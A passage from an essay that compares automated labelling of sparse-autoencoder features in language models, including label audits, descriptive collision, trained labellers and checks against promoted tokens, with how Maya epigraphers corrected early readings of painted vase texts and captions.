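| Features in the SAE | about 262,000 | about 16,000 |
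| Sample | 200 at random | the first 50 |
| Source of the labels | Neuronpedia | Delphi with Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| What counts as failure | no coherent pattern, or an inaccurate label | breaking any of five criteria, including brevity |
| Failures | 177 of 200 (88.5%) | 19 of 50 (38%) |

The failure rate depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Parkhamchuk and Payne failed one label because it took 89 words to list days of the week and time ranges, when "temporal information in formal event announcements" would have been enough. The long label was correct, and Meng and colleagues might well have passed it. Counting only factual errors lowers the failure rate in the second audit from 38% to 4%. Leaving out the features without a coherent pattern lowers the rate in the first from 88.5% to 49%.

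The choice of features to check also affects the result. Meng and colleagues noticed that good labels in Gemma Scope 2 were concentrated among the low-numbered features, so checking the first 50 there would probably have given a more favorable result. Depth may also matter, since their SAE reads the middle of the network. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested their labels at five depths of Gemma 2 9B, and the labels did worse halfway through the network than 30% of the way through.

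Liu and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They ran DAFI on 250 features from five layers of Gemma 2 2B, and the descriptions of both input and output passed for 215 of them (86%). They tested the input descriptions on passages that a language model had written from those descriptions, so the test could miss a second, unrelated meaning. Still, 86% is so far from 11.5% that a failure rate means little unless we know the SAE, the labeller and the definition of failure.

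### How labels go wrong

Some labels are too broad. Neuronpedia labeled a feature of the model Qwen3-4B "English negative contractions using 'n't'", but Han and colleagues' agent found that the feature responded to "can't" and stayed at zero on "won't" and "don't". The mistake is easy to make when the label is based on the passages that activate the feature most. Every "can't" in them is a negative contraction, and the passages with "won't" and "don't" that would have exposed the mistake are missing because they don't activate the feature.

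Labels can also be too narrow. *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels*, a 2026 post about 40 Gemma Scope 2 features, describes feature 62551, whose label was about Redbubble, a website for selling printed goods. The labelling model was given the top five passages, and the first three mentioned Redbubble. The fourth looked like questions and answers from a shop that sells honey. A wider label about selling things online would cover that passage too, but the seventh came from the release notes for a software fix and the eighth was about an Indian bandit. So a label that looks too narrow can belong to a feature with no clear pattern. Overall, the labels in this experiment scored close to chance.

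A feature may have several meanings, in which case any single label is incomplete. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent could not settle on one label for a feature in layer 4 of a Gemma 2 model. It ranked "coding snippets and equations" first and "terms related to medical research and methodologies" a close second, and its later guesses combined pharmacology with geometry. The agent reported that the feature had more than one meaning, which is better than choosing one label, but it can't distinguish a feature with two real meanings from one with no coherent meaning.

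Other features are best described by their effect on the model's output. EleutherAI describes one in the small model Pythia that activates on function words and punctuation. Its labelling model found no interesting pattern in those tokens, but then found that the feature makes words such as "her", "she" and "herself" more likely to come next. A good label is "promotes gendered pronouns", which nobody could get from the activating tokens. Parkhamchuk and Payne put about 15% of the features they looked at in this group and found that every automated method they tried mislabelled them.

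Liu and colleagues measured how often what a feature responds to differs in meaning from what it promotes. DAFI found good descriptions of both for 215 features. The two meanings were the same in 29.3% of these features and different but related in 63.7%. One feature with related meanings responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations, such as Malibu and Kauai. The researchers could not establish a connection in the remaining 7%, which include a feature that responds to the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

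So the input and output differ for 70.7% of these features, but that figure is not the share of ordinary labels that are misleading. The related group includes a feature that responds to trucks and promotes "freight" and "loading", and calling it the truck feature would not mislead anyone badly. The label "progress" would badly mislead somebody who amplified that feature expecting optimism. A language model helped sort the features into these groups and the authors reviewed the results, but the line between "same" and "related" is a matter of judgement.

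Some labels are plainly wrong. GPT-5 labelled a feature of Llama 3.1 8B as "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'". He et al. tested the label with a sentence about an analyst who checks some figures and signs a report. The sentence contained plenty of such verbs, but the feature's activation was zero. Their tool, SAEExplainer, labelled the feature as film titles that include the word "Hates". A sentence listing invented films such as *The Dog Hates Mondays* gave an activation of 12.44, more than four times the highest recorded on Neuronpedia.

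"Hates" is a third-person singular verb, so GPT-5's label was probably true of the passages it saw. The label could also count as an extreme case of one that is too broad. It is worse than the "can't" case because it sounds like something a linguist would expect to find in a language model, so people have less reason to check it. The new label isn't fully tested either, because the example doesn't separate the effect of the word from that of the film titles. The obvious next test is a sentence about a man who hates Mondays.

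### One label, many features

A label can be accurate and still fail to identify its feature if many features share the same description. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) calls this descriptive collision. Coe's label "Hero Twins" had the same problem, because he applied it to both the Young Lords and the Headband Gods.

McCann counted how many features shared a label in a set of 722 from two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Human experts had labelled the features for an earlier project on how features work together. The 722 features had 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", was on 101 features in 18 layers. Nearly three quarters of the labels were three words or shorter, which left little room for detail.

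McCann also measured how much a label narrows down which feature it belongs to. Suppose there are eight features. Four have the label "plural nouns", two have the label "she", and the last two have labels of their own. Picking one feature out of eight takes $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits of information. Someone who has read the label still has to choose among four features, two features or one, which on average takes

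$$\tfrac{4}{8}\times 2 + \tfrac{2}{8}\times 1 + \tfrac{2}{8}\times 0 = 1.25 \text{ bits}$$

The label has supplied the other 1.75 bits, or 58% of what is needed. In general, for $N$ features of which $n_a$ share the label $a$, the information that the labels supply is

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

Identifying one of the 722 features takes 9.50 bits of information. The labels provide 6.65 bits, or 70%. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven features.

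The experts often knew that their labels were too short, and they attached notes to 70 of the features. Anyone who copies only the labels loses the detail in these notes. More than half of the notes contain a hedge such as "mostly" or "except", and the notes for features labelled "plural nouns" mention algebra, scientific writing, several languages and the prediction of "are" and "were".

The 82.1% shouldn't be taken as a typical rate, though. Most of the most common labels concern singular and plural words, so the experts were working in a small area of grammar where labels were bound to repeat. Some collisions are also harmless, as McCann accepts, because a network may represent the same concept in several layers. On the other hand, the count misses some collisions because it treats "plural nouns" and "plural NPs" (noun phrases) as different labels.

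McCann expects machine-made labels to collide even more but didn't test this. He and colleagues tested something similar on 2,000 features from a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B, looking for features that point in very different directions but have similar descriptions. On their measure, where lower is better, Neuronpedia's default labels scored 15.92%, Claude's labels for the site scored 6.66%, and SAEExplainer's scored 3.74%. Neuronpedia had labelled one feature "technical terms related to web development and design" and another "technical terms related to databases and software development". SAEExplainer labelled one as the styling of web pages and the other as code that fills and updates databases. So at least some collision comes from vague labels and can be reduced.

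The usual scores for labels don't show whether a label distinguishes a feature from similar ones, since "plural nouns" may predict one plural-noun feature about as well as another. McCann suggests checking whether a label can separate the passages that activate a feature from those that activate its closest neighbours.

### Labels that train new labellers

Several groups now train models to label a feature from its direction in the network, without example passages. The groups have mostly used existing machine-made labels as the correct answers for training.

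Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) call Neuronpedia's labels "gold" in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained a labeller on these labels for Llama 3.1 8B. On a test of how well a label predicts activations, its labels for new features scored 45.1, slightly above the gold labels' 43.3. But the model that ran the test had also learned from Neuronpedia's labels, so if those labels share a fault, the test and the new labeller could have it too.

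Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*. They left the language model unchanged and trained only a small adapter, which converts a feature's direction into a form the model can read as if it were a word. In a model with 70 billion parameters, text written from the model's new labels activated the right feature 70% of the time, compared with 50% for text written from the training labels. Errors in the training labels can't inflate this result, because the test measures whether the text activates the feature.

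The new labels do improve on the old ones, but by less than the basic comparison suggests. Each method had six tries per feature, and the basic comparison used the same old label for all six. In a smaller model, the new labels led by 59.2% to 50.8%. When Pepper and colleagues replaced five of the six copies with paraphrases, the old labels' score rose to 56.1%. When the task was to recognise passages that activate a feature, the best adapter only tied with the old labels.

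A model can do better than the labels it learned from, probably because many of the errors are scattered. One label is too broad, another is about the wrong topic, and no rule connects them, so the model mostly learns what the good labels have in common. But if the labels share an error, such as describing what activates a feature and ignoring what it does to the output, the model will learn that error too. The belief that every fan marked a trader spread among Mayanists in much the same way.

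The simplest adapter that worked well also gives a reason for caution. It computes

$$f(h) = \alpha h + b$$

where $h$ is the feature's direction, $\alpha$ is a single number and $b$ is a list of numbers that is the same for every feature. Adding $b$ accounted for about 85% of the adapter's improvement at reproducing the training labels. Since $b$ contains nothing about any particular feature, most of that improvement came from getting the model to write something that looks like a label. The information about the feature itself comes in through $h$. A well-phrased label is therefore poor evidence that the model has understood the feature.

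Meng and colleagues tried to remove bad labels before training a labeller. They had a language model grade how consistent the passages were, how specific each label was and how many passages it fitted. They kept only the labels with high grades, checked 50 of these by hand and found them generally sound. A labeller trained on 48,000 of the filtered labels agreed with Neuronpedia on 52.3% of unseen features that had passed the same filter.

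This number is hard to interpret. The judge counted two labels as agreeing if one was a broader version of the other, so "negative contractions" would have matched "can't". The filter also excluded features without a coherent pattern from the test, and most features in the audit had no coherent pattern. The trained model will still write a label for any direction it receives, including those of the excluded features. Meng and colleagues warn that the model may inherit errors from Neuronpedia and advise users to check its labels independently.

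He and colleagues first trained a model to imitate Neuronpedia's labels, then had it write several candidate labels for each new feature. Another model wrote text to fit each candidate, and the researchers measured how strongly that text activated the feature. They then trained the labelling model to prefer the candidate that worked best over a plausible one that had done worse. The version trained only to imitate labels scored lowest on every measure. It labelled one feature "references to naval ships and their specifications", but none of the text written from that label activated the feature. After two rounds of correction, the label described the building and commissioning of ships, particularly for the Royal Navy, and all of the text written from it activated the feature.

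This kind of feedback can correct an error that all the training labels share, because it comes from the network. But He and colleagues scored each candidate by the highest activation that any of its texts produced. A label that fits only a feature's strongest activations can therefore score as well as one that covers the whole range, which is the same bias that top-activating examples introduced.

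## Checking a label against writing on the same object

He and colleagues corrected feature labels by writing new text and measuring how strongly a feature responded to it. Mayanists can't get new vases from the original painters, but many of the surviving ones have writing around the rim and beside the figures. During the 1980s epigraphers learned to read much of this writing, and they could then compare earlier interpretations of a vase with the words on it.

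### Reading the rim

Coe had noticed that the end of the rim text changes from pot to pot. In *Hieroglyphs on Maya Vessels*, Stuart (1989) explained that nearly every rim text has a person's name at or near the end. Some of these people are known from elsewhere. An onyx bowl at Dumbarton Oaks has the name of an early ruler who also appears in the king list of Palenque, and another bowl has the name of a known ruler of Ucanal.

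Stuart then compared short rim texts with long ones and found three patterns, each an expansion of the one before. In English they come out roughly as:

1. the drinking cup of X
2. the drinking cup for cacao of X
3. [opening signs] the drinking cup for cacao of X

The word for the cup is Wing-Quincunx, the compound that Coe had read as "on the Road of Fright". It has three parts, and by 1989 epigraphers could read *yu* at the beginning and *bi* at the end, because they knew these syllables from other words. In Mayan languages, *y-* before a noun that begins with a vowel means "his", "her" or "its". A compound that starts with *yu* and stands before a person's name therefore probably refers to something that person owns, and the word for it should begin with *u* and end in *b*.

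Stephen Houston and Barbara MacLeod independently found a word that fits. "To drink" is *uch'* in the Cholan languages and *uk'* in the Yucatecan ones, and adding a vowel and a *b* to a verb makes the name of a tool, in this case a cup. In colonial Tzotzil, another Mayan language, the word for a cup was *uch'obil*. The wing sign in the middle therefore had to be *ch'i* or *k'i*. Stuart preferred *ch'i* because of how scribes used the sign in other words, but epigraphers later settled on *k'i*. Boot (2005), in *Portraits of Four Kings of the Early Classic?*, translates *yuk'ib* literally as a person's "drink-instrument". So Houston and MacLeod had found the right meaning while specialists were still unsure of a consonant.

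Their argument relied partly on the pots. Someone who expects a word on a cup to mean "cup" and can search several dictionaries may well find a match, so the compound's appearance on cups can't also serve as an independent test. The plates were a better test. Stuart reports that Wing-Quincunx occurs on bowls and cylindrical vases but never on inscribed plates or dishes. In the same position on plates, Houston and Karl Taube had found the signs *u-la-ka*, for *u lak*, "the plate of".

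Stuart doesn't give the number of plates, but a few would be enough to matter. Suppose Wing-Quincunx appeared on half of all inscribed pots, whatever their shape. The chance that ten plates in a row would all lack it is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} \approx 0.001$$

A prayer about the Road of Fright would have no obvious reason to avoid plates.

After "cup" there is usually a preposition, *ti* or *ta*, followed by what seems to be the name of the drink. Stuart read one common group of signs as *ka-ka-wa*, which spells *kakaw*, "cacao". The sign Coe labeled "Fish" is a *ka* in this word. Stuart read a rarer group as *u-lu*, for *ul*, a maize gruel. On a vessel from a burial at Tikal, the scribe wrote the word for the cup, then four signs that seem to describe a cacao drink, and then the name and titles of a Tikal king.

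Stuart was less sure of the signs just before "cacao". He suggested that they referred to *itsimte*, a plant that Maya cooks used for seasoning. *The T(1016/)1017 Verbal Glyph of the PSS as k’uh(ul)/ch’uh(ul)-uy(-i) ‘It Became Holy’* (2020) has since given a different reading, in a translation of most of the rim text on one vase. It translates the description of the cacao as "raw" or "fresh" and leaves *te'el*, another word in that description, untranslated. This uncertainty about the recipe does not extend to the word for the cup, which is secure.

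### Painted pots, carved pots and an old god

The opening signs in the longest texts took more work. One of them is *tz'ib*, "to paint" or "to write", which Stuart had read two years earlier. It almost always occurs on painted vessels. On vessels with carved or incised decoration, the scribes used Coe's Bat instead.

Coe had identified this bat as the killer bat of Xibalba, but that wouldn't explain why carvers, and not painters, wrote about it. Stuart concluded that the compound referred to the carving, though he could read only the *yu* and *lu* attached to the bat's head. He expected the head to be another syllable ending in *u*. He warned that a meaning can fit every place where a sign occurs without being its literal translation. Epigraphers now usually read the bat as *xu* and the whole compound as *yuxul*, "its carving".

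The word *tz'ib* also appears outside the rim text. On some painted vessels, a scribe wrote *u tz'ib*, "his painting", followed by a personal name. Stuart read these phrases as artists' signatures. One of the names includes *its'at*, "artist" or "learned one". It would be odd to find *tz'ib* just before an artist's name if the word had nothing to do with painting.

Coe made a different sort of mistake with God N's head. He took the old god for a ruler of the underworld, so he was not surprised to find the head early in the sequence. But he had also noticed that it never appeared on the same vessel as another sign, which he called Step. Stuart explained that the two signs do the same job, that of a verb. If the head were the god's name, scribes would have replaced the name with a picture of a step, although that is possible in a script with many spellings for the same word.

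Stuart didn't know what the verb meant and thought it had little to do with the god. Epigraphers now read it as *t'abayi*, a verb for raising something or offering it up. Houston points out in *Building with Nobles* that old gods of this kind hold up the sky and the roofs of buildings in Maya art, so a god's head is a sensible way to write "raise". Coe had recognised the face correctly but wrongly assumed that a scribe who drew a god's face was writing about the god.

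The reading of the Initial Sign is still unsettled. Coe tentatively connected it with *emel*, "to descend", and quoted a colonial dictionary's phrase for people who "descended to Hell". In 1989 Stuart declined to propose a reading, though he knew that the sign also came before dates and verbs on monuments. Later scholars have proposed many readings, which Mora-Marín (2024) sorts into three groups. These include *ay*, a word saying that something exists, and *alay* or *lay*, a word pointing to something, like "this" or "here". Either would be a reasonable way to begin a text about a cup.

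The dispute is partly about spelling. Scribes sometimes attached the syllables *a*, *ya* and *la* to the Initial Sign, which give *ayal* or *alay* depending on their order. Mora-Marín (2023) argues for *ayal* because the spellings that support it are at least as common as those that favour *alay* and start much earlier. He attributes the *alay* spellings to the way scribes arranged signs in a block. He may be right, but if scribes could write syllables out of order, the order of the signs is slightly weaker evidence for either reading.

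| Sign | Coe's suggestion in 1973 | Later reading | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial Sign | "descend", for the soul's journey | disputed; "exists" and "this" or "here" are among the proposals | attached *a*, *ya* and *la* |
| God N | a ruler of the underworld | the verb *t'abayi*, "raise" or "offer up" | verb position; exchange with Step |
| Bat | the killer bat of Xibalba | *yuxul*, "its carving" | use on carved vessels where painted ones have *tz'ib* |
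| Wing-Quincunx | "on the Road of Fright" | *yuk'ib*, "his or her drinking cup" | known syllables *yu* and *bi*; use on cups but not on plates |
| Fish | the Hero Twins, reborn as fish | *ka* in *kakaw*, "cacao" | syllables that spell the word; position after "cup" and a preposition |

### Why the new readings were better

Coe's readings formed a coherent story in which a soul descends, meets an underworld god and a killer bat, travels the Road of Fright and finds the Twins reborn. The new readings also form a coherent text, a tag naming the pot, its contents and its owner. So coherence isn't enough to choose between the two translations.

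The new readings could fail in more ways than Coe's. An epigrapher who reads the sign at the end of "cup" as *bi* has to read it as *bi* in every other text too, or explain why not. If that produces nonsense on a stone monument at Palenque, it counts against the reading of the cup. Coe read one sign for its sound, another for its picture and a third for a character in the Popol Vuh, so a mistake in one reading had little effect on the others.

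The same kind of text also appears on other objects. In 1979 Peter Mathews read the glyphs on a jade ear ornament from Altun Ha, in Belize, as *u tup*, roughly "the ear ornament of", followed by its owner. Stuart found a closer match on Lintel 25 at Yaxchilan, a carved stone from above a doorway. Its text has a date, the God N verb, the Bat compound, the word *yotot*, "the house of", and the name of a woman. As the theory predicts for a building, the noun is "house" instead of "cup", and the scribe used the Bat compound because the text is carved.

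Coe, who looked for the same signs he had seen on the pots, had written that the sequence never appeared on monuments, except on one fake relief in New York. Stuart could recognise the formula even when the noun was different because he looked for the same grammar.

Stuart also found it on clothes. A man in the Bonampak murals wears a hipcloth with the Initial Sign and the God N verb. On Stela 9 at Calakmul, a woman's dress has the Initial Sign and *tz'ib*, but a sash covers the place where the noun should be. Her name continues on the other side. An owner's tag makes much more sense than a funeral chant on a dress that someone is wearing.

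These finds are strong evidence against Coe's Book of the Dead chant, but weaker evidence against his claim that the vases were made for funerals. Stuart thought that the cups had served their owners at meals and rituals before going into their graves, and Stuart (2013), in *ARCHIVES*, adds that the tags marked personal connections for prestige objects and gifts. But mourners could also have ordered a new cup painted with the dead man's name. The words "his cup" would be true in either case, so the tag can't show whether the owner used the cup in life, though wear and residues can help settle that.

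The rim text doesn't settle what the picture shows either. Coe had found no firm relation between the rim texts and the scenes, and Stuart's reading explains why there needn't be one, since a text that names the vessel can appear beside an unrelated picture. Stuart also doubted that the dates in rim texts were related to the scenes. He thought they recorded when artists painted or carved the vessels. If he was right, some of the dates that Coe had used as clues to the myths don't bear on them. Scholars needed the captions to check an interpretation of the picture.

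### Captions for strange creatures

Many vases show floating jaguars, dancing skeletons and animals that combine parts of several species. Their captions often contain a sign showing a face half covered by jaguar skin. Before 1989, scholars had several ideas about this sign. David Kelley connected it with the equinox. R. E. W. Adams and Jacinto Quirarte thought it was a title for lords of a jaguar lineage. Linda Schele, a leading epigrapher, read it as *balam ahau*, "hidden lord" or "jaguar lord", and thought the creatures were dead kings in the underworld.

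Schele's proposal was the best of these. It accounted for the face and the jaguar skin, and she had also considered which signs replaced each other in texts from Palenque and Tikal. But it didn't explain the small signs that scribes attached to the face. Houston and Stuart (1989), in *The Way Glyph*, noticed that these were usually *wa* in front and *ya* behind. At Palenque, scribes wrote the compound both with and without *wa*.

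If a scribe can leave out a syllable without changing the word, the syllable is probably a phonetic complement, a sign added to help with the pronunciation. English does this in "2nd", where the "nd" shows that the number is read as "second" and not "two". Houston and Stuart concluded that *wa* and *ya* were phonetic complements and that the face itself spelled *way*. Nikolai Grube had independently reached some of the same conclusions.

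They then checked whether the word made sense in the captions. A caption typically gives a creature's name, then *u way* ("his *way*"), then a lord's title or place name. On two different vases, a water jaguar is the *way* of a lord of Seibal. In Mayan languages, *way* and related words have to do with sleeping, dreaming, witchcraft and animal spirits. A lord could have an animal spirit, so translating *way* as "animal spirit" explains why the captions connect creatures with lords.

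It also explains why Adams had found real people in the texts on the Altar de Sacrificios vase. The captions do refer to real lords, but the figures are creatures that belong to those lords.

Houston and Stuart thought that their reading, together with the rim texts, undermined the underworld theory of vase painting. They wrote that death and the afterlife could no longer be considered the dominant themes of Maya pottery art, and that much of the imagery concerned how the Maya saw the self. This was a big conclusion to draw from one word. The reading does undermine the theory for vases with *way* captions, because Schele's dead lords were a main reason for placing those creatures in the underworld, but it has no direct bearing on a palace scene without a *way*.

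Houston and Stuart's own evidence also linked *way* with death. In at least one context, the *way* sign alternates with a sign associated with death, and scribes used *way* in a reference to a dead king of Yaxchilan. Houston and Stuart suggested that the Maya thought of the dead as asleep, which is plausible because people in many places think of them this way.

### From companion spirit to sorcery

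Houston and Stuart still had to choose an English translation for *way*. They used "co-essence", a term from the anthropologist John Monaghan for an animal or natural phenomenon that shares a person's consciousness. If someone wounds a person's co-essence, the person falls ill or dies. Modern Maya people have described such spirits as animals, dwarfs, comets and balls of fire that wander while their owners sleep.

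Houston and Stuart's list of dictionary entries supported a darker translation about as well. It includes "witchcraft", "to bewitch", and a sorcerer's animal familiar. Even in the Chol phrase they particularly valued, where the word means "other spirit", that spirit is the devil, who belongs to a woman. They preferred to avoid witchcraft, which they thought had doubtful relevance to many parts of the Maya region, and they suspected that Spanish ideas had influenced some of the entries. That suspicion was reasonable, because the friars who compiled colonial dictionaries tended to find the devil in Maya religion.

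Stuart later changed his mind. In a 2005 sourcebook he connected the creatures with sorcery, and *Maya Spooks* (Stuart 2012) describes them as dark forces that court sorcerers, and perhaps rulers, used to inflict harm or disease. He rejects the earlier descriptions of them as benign "animal companion spirits", but adds that the beings are complex and that his views are still changing. By then epigraphers were spelling the word *wahy*.

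The pictures support this change. Some *wahy* have features of ordinary animals, as a friendly companion spirit might, but many are skeletons or carry bowls of bones and eyeballs, and one has a name meaning "death in the middle of the road". In 2009 Christophe Helmke and Jesper Nielsen compared the creatures with the "bad winds" of colonial Maya healing texts, which both caused disease and were diseases in the form of living beings. This comparison explains the unpleasant names better than "co-essence" does. In *Classic Maya Wahys*, Baron (2024) also links the Classic creatures with sorcery and notes how specific their names and attributes are.

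Some of the earlier account may still be right. Marc Zender found that when *wahy* has no possessor, it takes an ending that Maya scribes also used for parts of the body. This suggests that a *wahy* belonged to a person more intimately than a pet or a weapon did. A *wahy* could have been both part of its owner and something the owner sent out at night to make an enemy ill.

Mercedes de la Garza disputes the emphasis on harm. She has argued that this power was a respected form of wisdom before the conquest and that Christian missionaries recast it as evil, though she accepts that Maya specialists could use it to help or to hurt people. Her objection matters because much of the evidence for sorcery comes from colonial documents and modern villages, which came at least as long after the vases as the Popol Vuh did. But the bowls of eyeballs date from the time of the vases, and they are hard to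 explain as a symbol of wisdom.

The revision also partly supports Coe. If the creatures spread disease and death, he was right to find them sinister, and Houston and Stuart went too far in dissociating the vases from death. He was still wrong to treat every painted vase as a scene in the underworld. Throughout these changes, epigraphers kept the reading *wahy* and their analysis of the captions' grammar. We can learn from a caption what the Maya called a creature, but we need other evidence to know what they thought it did.

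### A serpent and a monkey's face

Labels for images on stone monuments had similar problems. On Lintel 14 at Yaxchilan, a huge serpent winds around a noblewoman epigraphers nicknamed Lady Chak-Skull. Schele and the art historian Mary Miller had called such snakes "vision serpents" because they thought the snakes depicted hallucinations that people had after drawing their own blood.

Houston and Stuart found a caption on the lintel that gives the snake's name, *kaanal chak bay kan*, and identifies it as Lady Chak-Skull's *way*. On another Yaxchilan lintel, a serpent is the *way* of K'awil, a god with a snake for a leg. So at least some of these snakes had names and owners, which a general label like "vision" left out.

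But the caption doesn't show that Schele and Miller were wrong about the hallucinations. It identifies the snake without explaining how anyone came to see it, and a *way* has a lot to do with dreams. Houston and Stuart also made a guess about Lintel 13, a companion to Lintel 14, where the text mentions the birth of Lady Chak-Skull's son and a human face comes out of the serpent's mouth. They sensibly asked whether the scene was a metaphor for birth but didn't claim that it was. No caption identifies the face as the baby.

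God C was harder to identify because he appears in different places. His head looks like a monkey's and is one of the most common signs in Maya writing. Scholars had connected it with the pole star, a monkey day in the calendar, lordship, craftsmen and the top of the sky. In 1986 Schele and Miller, using earlier work by Stuart, identified God C as blood in the form of a person. They had noticed his head in scrolls of liquid in scenes of sacrifice, and in a group of signs with drops attached.

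In *Of Mice and Monkeys*, Ringle (1988) objected that "blood" was too restrictive. In Classic art the same head also appears inside a tree, a toad, a mountain monster and various gods. If the sign means "sacred", it is much easier to see what these have in common with a sacrifice. Like a feature label based only on the strongest examples, "blood" covered the most striking cases but left out many others.

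Ringle returned to Thomas Barthel's 1952 proposal that the God C sign was *k'u* or *ch'u*, "god". On one vase in Coe's catalogue, God L sits facing six other gods. The text names all six, with the God C sign in front of each name. If the sign were the name of one god, the text would name him six times, whereas "god" works as a title for all of them. A series of pictures in the Madrid Codex, a later Maya book, has the same arrangement, and the only figure there with God C's head has a different name in the caption.

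The phonetic evidence was thinner, as Ringle admitted. Landa drew a spelling of a month's name that seems to consist of *ku* and the God C sign. He wrote the name as Cumhu, but other sources have Cumku, so the sign probably supplied *k'u*, though the spelling leaves out the *m*. A few scribes also added *u* or *lu* after the sign. These additions fit the readings *k'u* and *k'ul*, and *k'ul* also means "god" in Yucatec.

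One of Ringle's arguments was strained. The usual lowland words for monkeys didn't explain why a monkey should spell *k'u*, so he turned to a highland word, *k'oy*, "spider monkey", and suggested that both its consonant and its vowel had changed as it passed into the lowlands. His reading doesn't depend on this argument. Epigraphers now read God C as *k'uh*, "god", or *k'uhul*, "holy", and the title of the 2020 paper on rim texts relies on the same reading. The liquid in the sacrifice scenes may still be blood. An artist could mark blood as holy, just as he could a tree, so a description of the scene can be correct even if the reading of the sign is wrong.

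### What activates a feature and what it promotes

The closest thing to a caption for a neural network's feature is the list of words that the feature makes more likely in the network's output. The words are in ordinary language, so researchers don't have to decipher them, and they can get the list without looking at the passages that activate the feature.

A language model keeps a list of numbers, or direction, for each token it can produce. At the end of its calculation, it compares its activity with all of these directions and gives each token a score. If a feature with direction $d$ and activation $f$ contributes $f d$ to the activity, it changes the score of a token $w$ by

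$$\Delta s_w = f\,(u_w \cdot d)$$

where $u_w$ is the token's direction. The tokens with the largest values of $u_w \cdot d$ are the ones the feature promotes most.

The toy feature C from earlier, with direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, shows how this works. Suppose the model has only these four tokens:

| Token | Direction $u_w$ | $u_w \cdot d$ |
|---|---|---|
| "freight" | $(1, 2)$ | 2.2 |
| "loading" | $(2, 1)$ | 2.0 |
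| "the" | $(1, -0.5)$ | 0.2 |
| "whilst" | $(-2, 1)$ | −0.4 |

C mainly promotes "freight" and "loading". At an activation of 1, it raises the score of "freight" by 2 more than it raises the score of "the". Models turn scores into probabilities by taking exponentials, so this multiplies the probability of "freight" relative to "the" by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

This calculation treats the feature as if it acted directly on the output. Later layers can change or cancel a feature's contribution, so the list tends to be more reliable for features near the end of the network. Researchers can also turn the feature up, run the model and record which words become more likely. This test includes the effects of the later layers, but turning a feature up far beyond its normal range may produce words that it never promotes in ordinary use.

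Suppose a labeller has seen only C's top-activating passages and called C "trucks". The promoted words support this label, roughly as "cacao" on a cup supports the idea that people drank from it. If the label were "French cookery", the words would be a good reason to look at the passages again. But they don't support "trucks" very precisely, because "road transport", "ports" and "shipping companies" would fit "freight" and "loading" just as well.

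The comparison is useful because its two sides can be wrong independently of each other. One set of numbers in an SAE determines when a feature is active, and another determines what the feature adds to the SAE's copy of the model's activity. A label based on passages depends on the first set and on which passages the researchers collected, while the list of promoted words depends on the second set and on the model's vocabulary. A misleading collection of passages, which caused many of the bad labels in the audits, therefore can't also distort the list.

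But the two sides are not fully independent. The same training produced both sets of numbers, and words about trucks often come before words about freight in the training text. Some agreement is therefore likely even if the label is only roughly right. If the same language model describes both the passages and the promoted words, it can make the same mistake in both descriptions, especially if it is shown the first before writing the second.

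A Mayanist who reads a caption has a similar problem, since the same painter usually made both the picture and the writing. The caption is still useful because epigraphers worked out the syllables from thousands of other texts, without using this picture. The promoted words are similarly useful because the meaning of "freight" comes from English and doesn't depend on the SAE.

In a fairer test, a labeller would see only the passages and write a label. A separate judge would see only that label and ten lists of promoted words, and would pick the list that came from the same feature. A judge who guessed would be right 10% of the time. If the other nine lists came from randomly chosen features, the test would be easy, because a very vague label would be enough to tell trucks from French cookery. Taking them from features close to the right one would test whether the label was precise.

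An accurate label can also fail this test. A correct description of the passages that activate Liu and colleagues' "progress" feature would not lead a judge to its list of promoted words, which contains "whilst". The passages are evidence of what activates the feature, while the promoted words are evidence of how it affects the model's output, so when they disagree, the researchers may need two labels. Epigraphers similarly describe the head of God N as both a picture of an old god and a verb for raising something.

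## When later myths gave the right answer

Epigraphers rejected most of Coe's readings of the rim text, but his hunch that the Hero Twins of the Popol Vuh appear on the vases seems to have been right, although he first identified the wrong young men as the twins. The Maize God, whom he had thought nearly absent, turned out to be one of the most common figures. Scholars reached both conclusions partly by using stories written down or told centuries after the painters died.

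### Can a meaning last 800 years?

George Kubler, the Yale art historian who had objected to Coe's underworld scenes, also had a more general argument against using later stories. He took it from Erwin Panofsky's work on medieval Europe. Medieval artists gave Christian meanings to forms copied from Greek and Roman art, and they illustrated ancient stories in forms that looked nothing like Greek or Roman ones. Panofsky called this disjunction. Chinchilla Mazariegos (2017) explains in *Art and Myth of the Ancient Maya* that Kubler thought the same could have happened in Mesoamerica, the region of Mexico and northern Central America to which the Maya belong, after the Classic cities fell and again after the Spanish brought Christianity. The same picture could therefore mean different things before and after such a break. Kubler wanted scholars to rely on the ancient works and on what archaeologists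 found with them.

Kubler could be harsh about using living Maya people's beliefs to interpret the distant past. Taube (2018), in *Studies in Ancient Mesoamerican Art and Architecture*, recalls that Kubler compared it to performing an "autopsy".

The Twins' history contains a good example of disjunction. In June 1543, Q'eqchi' Maya performers in highland Guatemala danced the Twins' victory over the lords of Xibalba at a festival held by Dominican friars. According to Coe, the friars saw that the story could help them teach Christ's descent into hell. In the Christian version, Hunahpu stood for Christ and his brother Xbalanque became a kind of devil, so a scholar who had only that version would badly misunderstand Xbalanque.

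But the dance is also evidence for continuity. The performers were not K'iche', so the story was known beyond the people who wrote the Popol Vuh. Landa also mentions a Xibalba dance in Yucatan, far from the highlands.

Coe and Taube answered Kubler mostly with examples. Coe had noticed that the lumpy anklets on very old figurines from Tlatilco, in central Mexico, are almost identical to the cocoon leg pieces of modern Yaqui deer dancers. Taube knows of no better explanation for the anklets. But Kubler could have accepted this, because people can keep wearing an object after they change their minds about what it means.

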